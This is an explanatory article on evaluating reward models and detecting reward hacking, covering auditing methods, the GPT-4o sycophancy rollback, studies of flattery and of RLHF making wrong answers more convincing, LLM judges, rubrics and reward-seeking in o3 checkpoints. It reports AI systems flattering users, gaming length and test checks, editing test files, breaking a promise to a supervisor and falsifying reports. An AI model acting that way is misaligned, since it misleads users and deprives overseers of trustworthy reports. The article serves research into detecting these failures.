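A reward model that gave every answer the same score would pass this test. Developers therefore also need small edits that change the meaning, such as changing "hold the button for ten seconds" to "hold the button for two seconds". According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, the benchmark RM-Bench tests both sensitivity to subtle changes in content and resistance to differences in style.

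A lower score may be justified if a paraphrase loses a detail or sounds awkward. People should therefore check a sample of the rewritten answers before the developer treats a drop in score as a flaw in the reward model.

### Describing what a dataset rewards

Developers can also examine the comparisons before they train a reward model. They label how the two answers in each pair differ on a list of features, then fit a simple model of the raters' choices:

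P(A preferred to B) = σ(w₁ · d₁ + … + w_m · d_m)

Each d is the difference between the answers on one feature, such as length or agreement with the user, and each w is the weight that best fits the choices.

Sharma and colleagues used this approach to analyze sycophancy. Their features predicted choices about as well as a large reward model did, so the list probably covered most of what was predictable. Much lower accuracy would have meant that the list was missing something important.

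A developer can use such a description to spot a bias in the data, but not to determine what a reward model will learn from it. Raters may often prefer responses with a certain feature only because it accompanies something else they value, as jargon probably did in the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined.

### Watching the policy during training

As training changes the policy, its answers move away from any fixed test set, but a second reward model that the policy isn't optimizing can still score them. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the two reward models' scores as a measure of overoptimization. A growing gap alone doesn't justify stopping training, because random errors widen it even while the gold reward is still rising. A fall in the second model's score is a better warning, as long as that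 model doesn't share the proxy's biases.

Simple statistics such as answer length can also help detect a flawed reward model. In the *Nemotron-Cascade* experiments, training curves showed that a reward model with 7 billion weights encouraged longer answers, which raised its scores, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-weight model. Tracking length takes almost no effort, but it reveals only gaming that involves length.

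People can detect a wider range of problems by comparing the new policy's answers with those from an earlier checkpoint. Small declines take many comparisons to detect. If the new policy's true win rate is 45%, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result requires nearly 800 independent comparisons. The judges should have more time than the original raters and be able to check facts, or they may approve the same errors.

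A network's internal states may also contain evidence of gaming. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reports that a policy's hidden states differed between eight overoptimized answers and eight normal ones. Sixteen answers are too few to establish how reliable this signal is.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that uses the reward model's internal representations. Two networks are trained against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The Hacker is a policy trained to get high scores while avoiding detection. The Auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's representation of an answer and estimates the probability that the answer got its score without gaming the reward model.

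The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. The genuine ones are preferred answers from the comparisons that also pass a check specific to the task. To find likely exploits among the Hacker's answers, the method calculates

suspicion = (1 − C) · G

G is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer matches the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one in the reward model's internal space. If the rejected answer scores 0, the preferred answer 1 and the Hacker's answer 3, G is 2. If C is 0.9, the Hacker's answer looks like a better version of the preferred one, and suspicion is only 0.2. If C is 0.2, suspicion is 1.6.

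In ordinary training, the Auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious answers:

reduced reward = score · (probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

With γ = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.71 if the probability is 0.89, and 0.04 if it is 0.21. The formula works only if scores are positive, since it would raise a negative score towards zero. Developers therefore have to set the overall level of the scores, which comparisons do not determine.

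The researchers tested the method on sycophancy, excess length and cheating on coding tests, using three language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The table compares the starting Llama 3.1 8B model with the same model after ordinary PPO and after PPO with the Auditor.

| Outcome | Starting model | PPO | PPO with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
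| Rate of gaming the coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |

Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers helped less, leaving a sycophancy rate of 43.1%.

On high-scoring answers from this model, the Auditor's error rates ranged from 4.4% to 8.6%, depending on the task and the type of error. In a separate experiment, its average AUC (the chance that it ranks a random exploit as more suspicious than a random genuine answer) was 0.82. The error rates in the first test imply an AUC of at least 0.85 on every task, so the two results must come from different sets of answers. The AUC of 0.82 is a safer guide to performance on new data.

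Even the lower error rates would produce many false alarms early in training. If 2% of answers are exploits, and the detector catches 93% of them but also flags 5% of genuine answers, only about 28% of its alarms are correct. With the same error rates, about 93% of alarms are correct when 40% of answers are exploits. The method is therefore better at limiting widespread gaming than at finding the first exploits.

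An Auditor trained on sycophancy also worked on length, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. Transfer between either of these and coding was weaker, with an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss exploits that align with the raters' preferences and errors that come from the comparisons themselves. For example, if raters prefer padded answers, the Auditor may classify padding as genuine.

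### Reconstructing the reward from the policy

An outside auditor often has no access to the reward model. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a second method from the same group for this case. The method needs only the policy's answers from before and after training, and it uses contrastive inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from the change in behavior.

For each prompt, the method mixes one answer from the trained policy with four from the starting model. It then trains a network to assign scores R that pick out the trained policy's answer:

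P(answer i came from the trained policy) = exp(R_i) / (sum of exp(R_j) over all five answers)

The network's score in effect estimates how much more likely training has made each answer, which is also the basis of DPO's implicit reward. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal representations into a few active features at a time, then splits each score into contributions from separate features.

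To find the features behind gaming, an auditor supplies about 100 to 500 known examples of gamed answers. The method flags a feature if its average contribution on these examples is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, if restating the question usually adds 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but adds 0.5 in gamed answers, the method flags it because its contribution is three standard deviations above normal.

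Beigi and colleagues first tested the reconstruction on policies they had trained from Llama 2 7B with five known reward models. The reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones and agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. The researchers then tested detection on three kinds of gaming. The table gives the AUC for the reconstructed features, the original reward score and a simple rule designed for each kind.

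| Kind of gaming | Reconstructed features | Reward score | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated overoptimization | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Excess length | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

For length, the flagged features included restating points and adding unnecessary caveats. Developers could look for these features in future training runs. But the method works only after training has finished, and someone must already have recognized the kind of gaming in order to supply examples of it.

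### What a passed test can rule out

The table lists what a good result makes unlikely and what it leaves possible.

| Test | Problem that a good result makes unlikely | Problem that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts, raters and language models | Reliance on familiar prompts, raters or writing styles | Errors that all raters share |
| *RewardBench 2* | Poor judgment of answers with a known ranking | Poor results with a particular policy |
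| Accuracy and variance on the policy's answers | Poor ranking or slow learning at the start | Errors on answers that the policy learns later |
| Rewritten answers | Dependence on the tested wording or format | Dependence on other features |
| Description of the dataset | A strong imbalance in a listed feature | A shortcut that the reward model learns anyway |
| Second reward model | Gaming of errors that only the first model makes | Gaming of errors that both make |
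| Human ratings during training | A large decline that the judges can recognize | A small decline, or errors that the judges miss |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | Widespread gaming like the Hacker's | Gaming that resembles the raters' preferences |
| *IR³* | Widespread gaming of a known kind | Gaming of an unknown kind |

Sample size limits all these tests. If a developer checks 3,000 random answers and finds none that the reward model badly overrates, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a best-of-1,000 sample would contain at least one such answer 63% of the time, and the reward model would probably select it. Developers can find rare errors more easily by drawing many answers and having people read the highest-scoring ones, which are likely to include any that are badly overrated.

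## Do user feedback, AI judges and rubrics avoid these failures?

Most tests of a reward model miss errors that all its raters share. Developers can rely less on paid raters by taking the reward from other sources, such as the people who use the product, another language model, a written list of criteria, or a program that checks the answer. Each source removes some of the problems with paid raters' comparisons but adds others.

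### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

Users know what they wanted when they asked, and a popular chatbot collects far more ratings from them than contractors could supply. With that much data, a reward model is less likely to overfit to quirks in a few comparisons. But users often rate responses about their own plans or opinions, and they do so before trying the advice. The ratings also come only from users who choose to give them.

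On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the language models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such models against several reward signals at once and chooses how much each one counts. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

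OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 points above an agreeing answer, while user feedback scores the agreeing answer 0.5 points higher. If the primary signal counts for 70% and user feedback for 30%, the correction leads by 0.06 points. If they count equally, the agreeing answer leads by 0.10. At β = 0.1, the first weighting multiplies the odds of a correction by 1.8, and the second multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.7.

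Before the release, OpenAI's standard test sets showed no problem, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' positive response. The user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it shared the main weakness of the new reward signal, which is that both favor flattery if users like it.

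By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its later account, it said it would also change its release process by testing for sycophancy, letting volunteers try some updates early, and giving more weight to testers' impressions. It also promised to block a release over behavior problems even when user trials looked good. OpenAI did not commit in either account to dropping thumbs ratings as a reward. The commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI,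 who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because its possible failures are poorly understood.

The incident is strong evidence that a major developer's tests can miss sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about thumbs ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish an experiment that separated their effects.

### Why satisfied users are a weak safeguard

A study by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, measured how flattering answers affect the people who receive them. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the researchers tested 11 leading language models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

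In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people read or discussed a personal conflict and received either validating or non-validating answers from a language model. Those who received validation became more convinced that they were right, and their willingness to apologize or repair the relationship fell by 10% to 28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received validation apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not.

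Participants nevertheless rated the validating answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use that model again. They often described it as objective or fair. Neither a neutral tone nor telling them the answer came from an AI reduced the effect on their judgment.

These ratings measure users' preferences more directly than an analysis of old comparisons can, because participants judged advice about their own situations. But the researchers didn't train a policy on the ratings, and all participants were English speakers in the United States. Participants also often read supposedly neutral answers as mild approval, so the study had no neutral comparison.

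OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction would help if people later regretted following flattering advice. But someone who follows such advice and never apologizes may never learn what an apology would have achieved, and may stay satisfied. In an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations, cited by The Decoder, users at first gave good ratings even to some conversations that had undermined their ability to make decisions.

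### Evaluators who only have to judge correctness

Flattery might matter less if evaluators had no personal stake and only judged whether an answer was correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to such evaluators.

In one task, a policy based on Llama 2 7B answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against a reward model fitted either to Arena votes or to people's judgments of similar arguments. The other task was programming, where the reward was 1 if a program passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose this rule to imitate their evaluators, who usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

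They hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an answer came from the policy before or after training. The table gives the results for 250 questions per task. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

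| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely improved. The evaluators' error rate of 58.5% was worse than chance. The students spent slightly more time on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so less effort doesn't explain the decline in their accuracy. The trained policy invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues used correctness itself as the reward,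 the policy became more accurate and misled people far less often.

The experiment doesn't establish that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, while the policy received only a short opening section. When they asked GPT-4o to check these sections, it judged that almost nine in ten lacked the information needed to answer. So the policy couldn't learn to find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize one, which left persuasive writing as the main way to raise the score.

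Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Arena votes, using a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose above 70% instead of falling. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy didn't fall, but it stayed near chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, and they tested only one of the three cases.

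An online version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team, Wen and colleagues. They say that shortened text is common in training software, and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to check a long source. The critics accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment measures how strong the effect is in practice.

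The results apply best to tasks where the reward can't depend on whether an answer is correct. The helpdesk's raters are in a similar position because they have no broken printer to test the answers on. If the company gave them one, the same training method might make the assistant more accurate.

### Language models as judges

A generative reward model writes an assessment of an answer before giving a verdict. Developers can prompt an existing language model to act as the judge (often called LLM-as-a-judge) or train one for the purpose. *RRC* (2026), a paper on using generative reward models in reinforcement learning, trained both ordinary and generative reward models on the same comparisons. The ordinary models learned only which answer people preferred, while the generative ones also learned from people's written feedback and comparative analysis, so both still depended on raters' opinions.

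Judges that only compare pairs of answers don't directly provide the scores that reinforcement learning needs. One solution is to compare every pair of answers in a group and score each answer by its share of wins, which takes 28 comparisons for eight answers. This share is a Borda count, so an answer's score depends on which other answers the policy happened to generate.

A judge that works only from a prompt has no comparison data of its own to overfit, but a developer who tries 50 prompts and keeps the one that best matches 200 human choices can still overfit to those choices. The judge's ratings depend on both the prompt and the judge's training, which probably included human feedback. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that a policy trained on such ratings learns to satisfy one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots and stylistic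 biases.

Experiments on surface features support part of this argument. Language models used as judges favored bold type, and chose sycophantic answers much more often than people did, so replacing people with these judges would have strengthened the preference for flattery. Lai and colleagues found that a judge can choose the right answer for the wrong reason, so a written explanation doesn't guarantee a sound verdict.

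AI judges may also favor answers that resemble their own. This bias is hard to measure because a language model that writes good answers may also judge well, and so may choose its own answers for their quality. One way to separate bias from good judgment is to have two language models, A and B, answer the same questions and judge the results. Suppose people choose A's answers 50% of the time, A chooses them 62% of the time, and B chooses them 41% of the time. Each model then chooses its own answers about 10 percentage points more often than people do. If both models chose A's answers 62% of the time, the cause would be a preference they share.

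Even a judge that is rarely fooled can harm training on hard tasks. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones, perhaps because they open with a confident claim to have checked everything. The reward is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so the ratio of correct to wrong answers among them doesn't change.

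share correct among accepted answers = c / (c + 0.02 · (1 − c))

Here c is how often the starting model is correct. About 93% of accepted answers are correct when c = 20%, but only about 34% are when c = 1%. In the second case, even a policy that always satisfies the judge would be wrong about two-thirds of the time. If falsely claiming to have checked is easier to learn than the task, training in small steps could produce an even worse result.

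### Rubrics

With a rubric, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion on a list, and the score is

score = (w₁ · c₁ + … + w_m · c_m) / (w₁ + … + w_m)

where each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, and each w is that criterion's weight. Lambert classes rubrics as a form of AI feedback specific to each prompt. Their main advantage over a learned score is that developers can read them. If answers get too long, a developer can see whether any criterion encourages it and add one that penalizes padding.

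The policy can still satisfy the rubric without helping the user. Suppose the helpdesk's rubric gives one point each for naming a likely cause, listing steps in order, saying when to call a technician, and being friendly. A two-line answer that fixes the printer earns two of the four points. A long answer that blames the wrong part can earn all four by including a sentence for each criterion.

The company could add a criterion with a weight of 10 for whether the steps fix the fault. The working answer would then score 12 out of 14 and the wrong one 4. But this works only if the judge can identify which steps fix the printer, and a language model may be no better at this than the raters were. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists selective compliance and concealed errors among the ways policies exploit judges and rubrics.

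Rubrics can also overfit. If someone writes the criteria after reading a few sample answers, the criteria may cover the mistakes in those answers but miss the ones the policy makes later. The score depends on what the author thinks matters and whether the judge thinks an answer provides it. A company with one author and one judge may have less disagreement in its data than it would with 40 raters, but only because it asks fewer people.

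### Answers that a program can check

For mathematics and some programming, developers can avoid both raters and judges. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward for DeepSeek R1's reasoning training as

reward = accuracy + 0.1 · format

A wrong answer in the required format earns at most 0.1, so the format can't make up for a wrong answer. DeepSeek didn't use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Its researchers suspected that one would add opportunities for gaming at every step.

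A reward computed by a program has no comparisons to overfit and doesn't favor long or flattering text. It still depends on the judgment of whoever wrote the problems and checks, and it measures only what the program examines. Wang and colleagues point out that a correct number earns full reward even if the policy guessed it or gave false reasoning for it. The programming reward in the experiment by Wen and colleagues also came from an automatic check, but two easy tests were too few to make the policy write correct programs.

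A policy with access to the software around a task may also tamper with the check. When Redwood Research rewarded two language models for writing programs that passed unit tests, both learned to edit the test files. A developer can keep tests out of the policy's reach and add harder ones, but such tests can't be used to judge whether an explanation of a tax form is clear or advice about a quarrel is wise.

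### Models that reason about the grader

Any of these methods might also teach a language model to work out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a program or a monitor. A reward-seeking model acts like a well-behaved one when the grader rewards what the developer intends, so more training examples with correct rewards may not remove the tendency.

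To distinguish them, the researchers changed the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how an AI model behaves, so the copies have no behavior to imitate. The measure is

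gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the behavior) − logit(rate when the other party prefers it)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The two sources must conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users share it. The researchers checked the method on three models that they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target in most tests, but on three of four coding tests the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader.

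Højmark and colleagues then examined four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader's style grew during the run. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

Another test measured honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after seeing documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after seeing documents in which the grader rewards honesty. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. On the logit scale, the gap between the two rates grew from 0.7 at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its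 rate before it saw any documents, so the result mainly showed that believing the grader rewards honesty could make the model honest. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

The evidence of growth comes from a single training run, and the checkpoints weren't the finished model. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean the method failed. They didn't check broadly whether the fine-tuning changed the models in other ways.

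Redwood's two models, which had learned to edit test files, provided a separate check. Training to pass the tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the models learned something broader than how to edit them.

Newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Anthropic also found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training.
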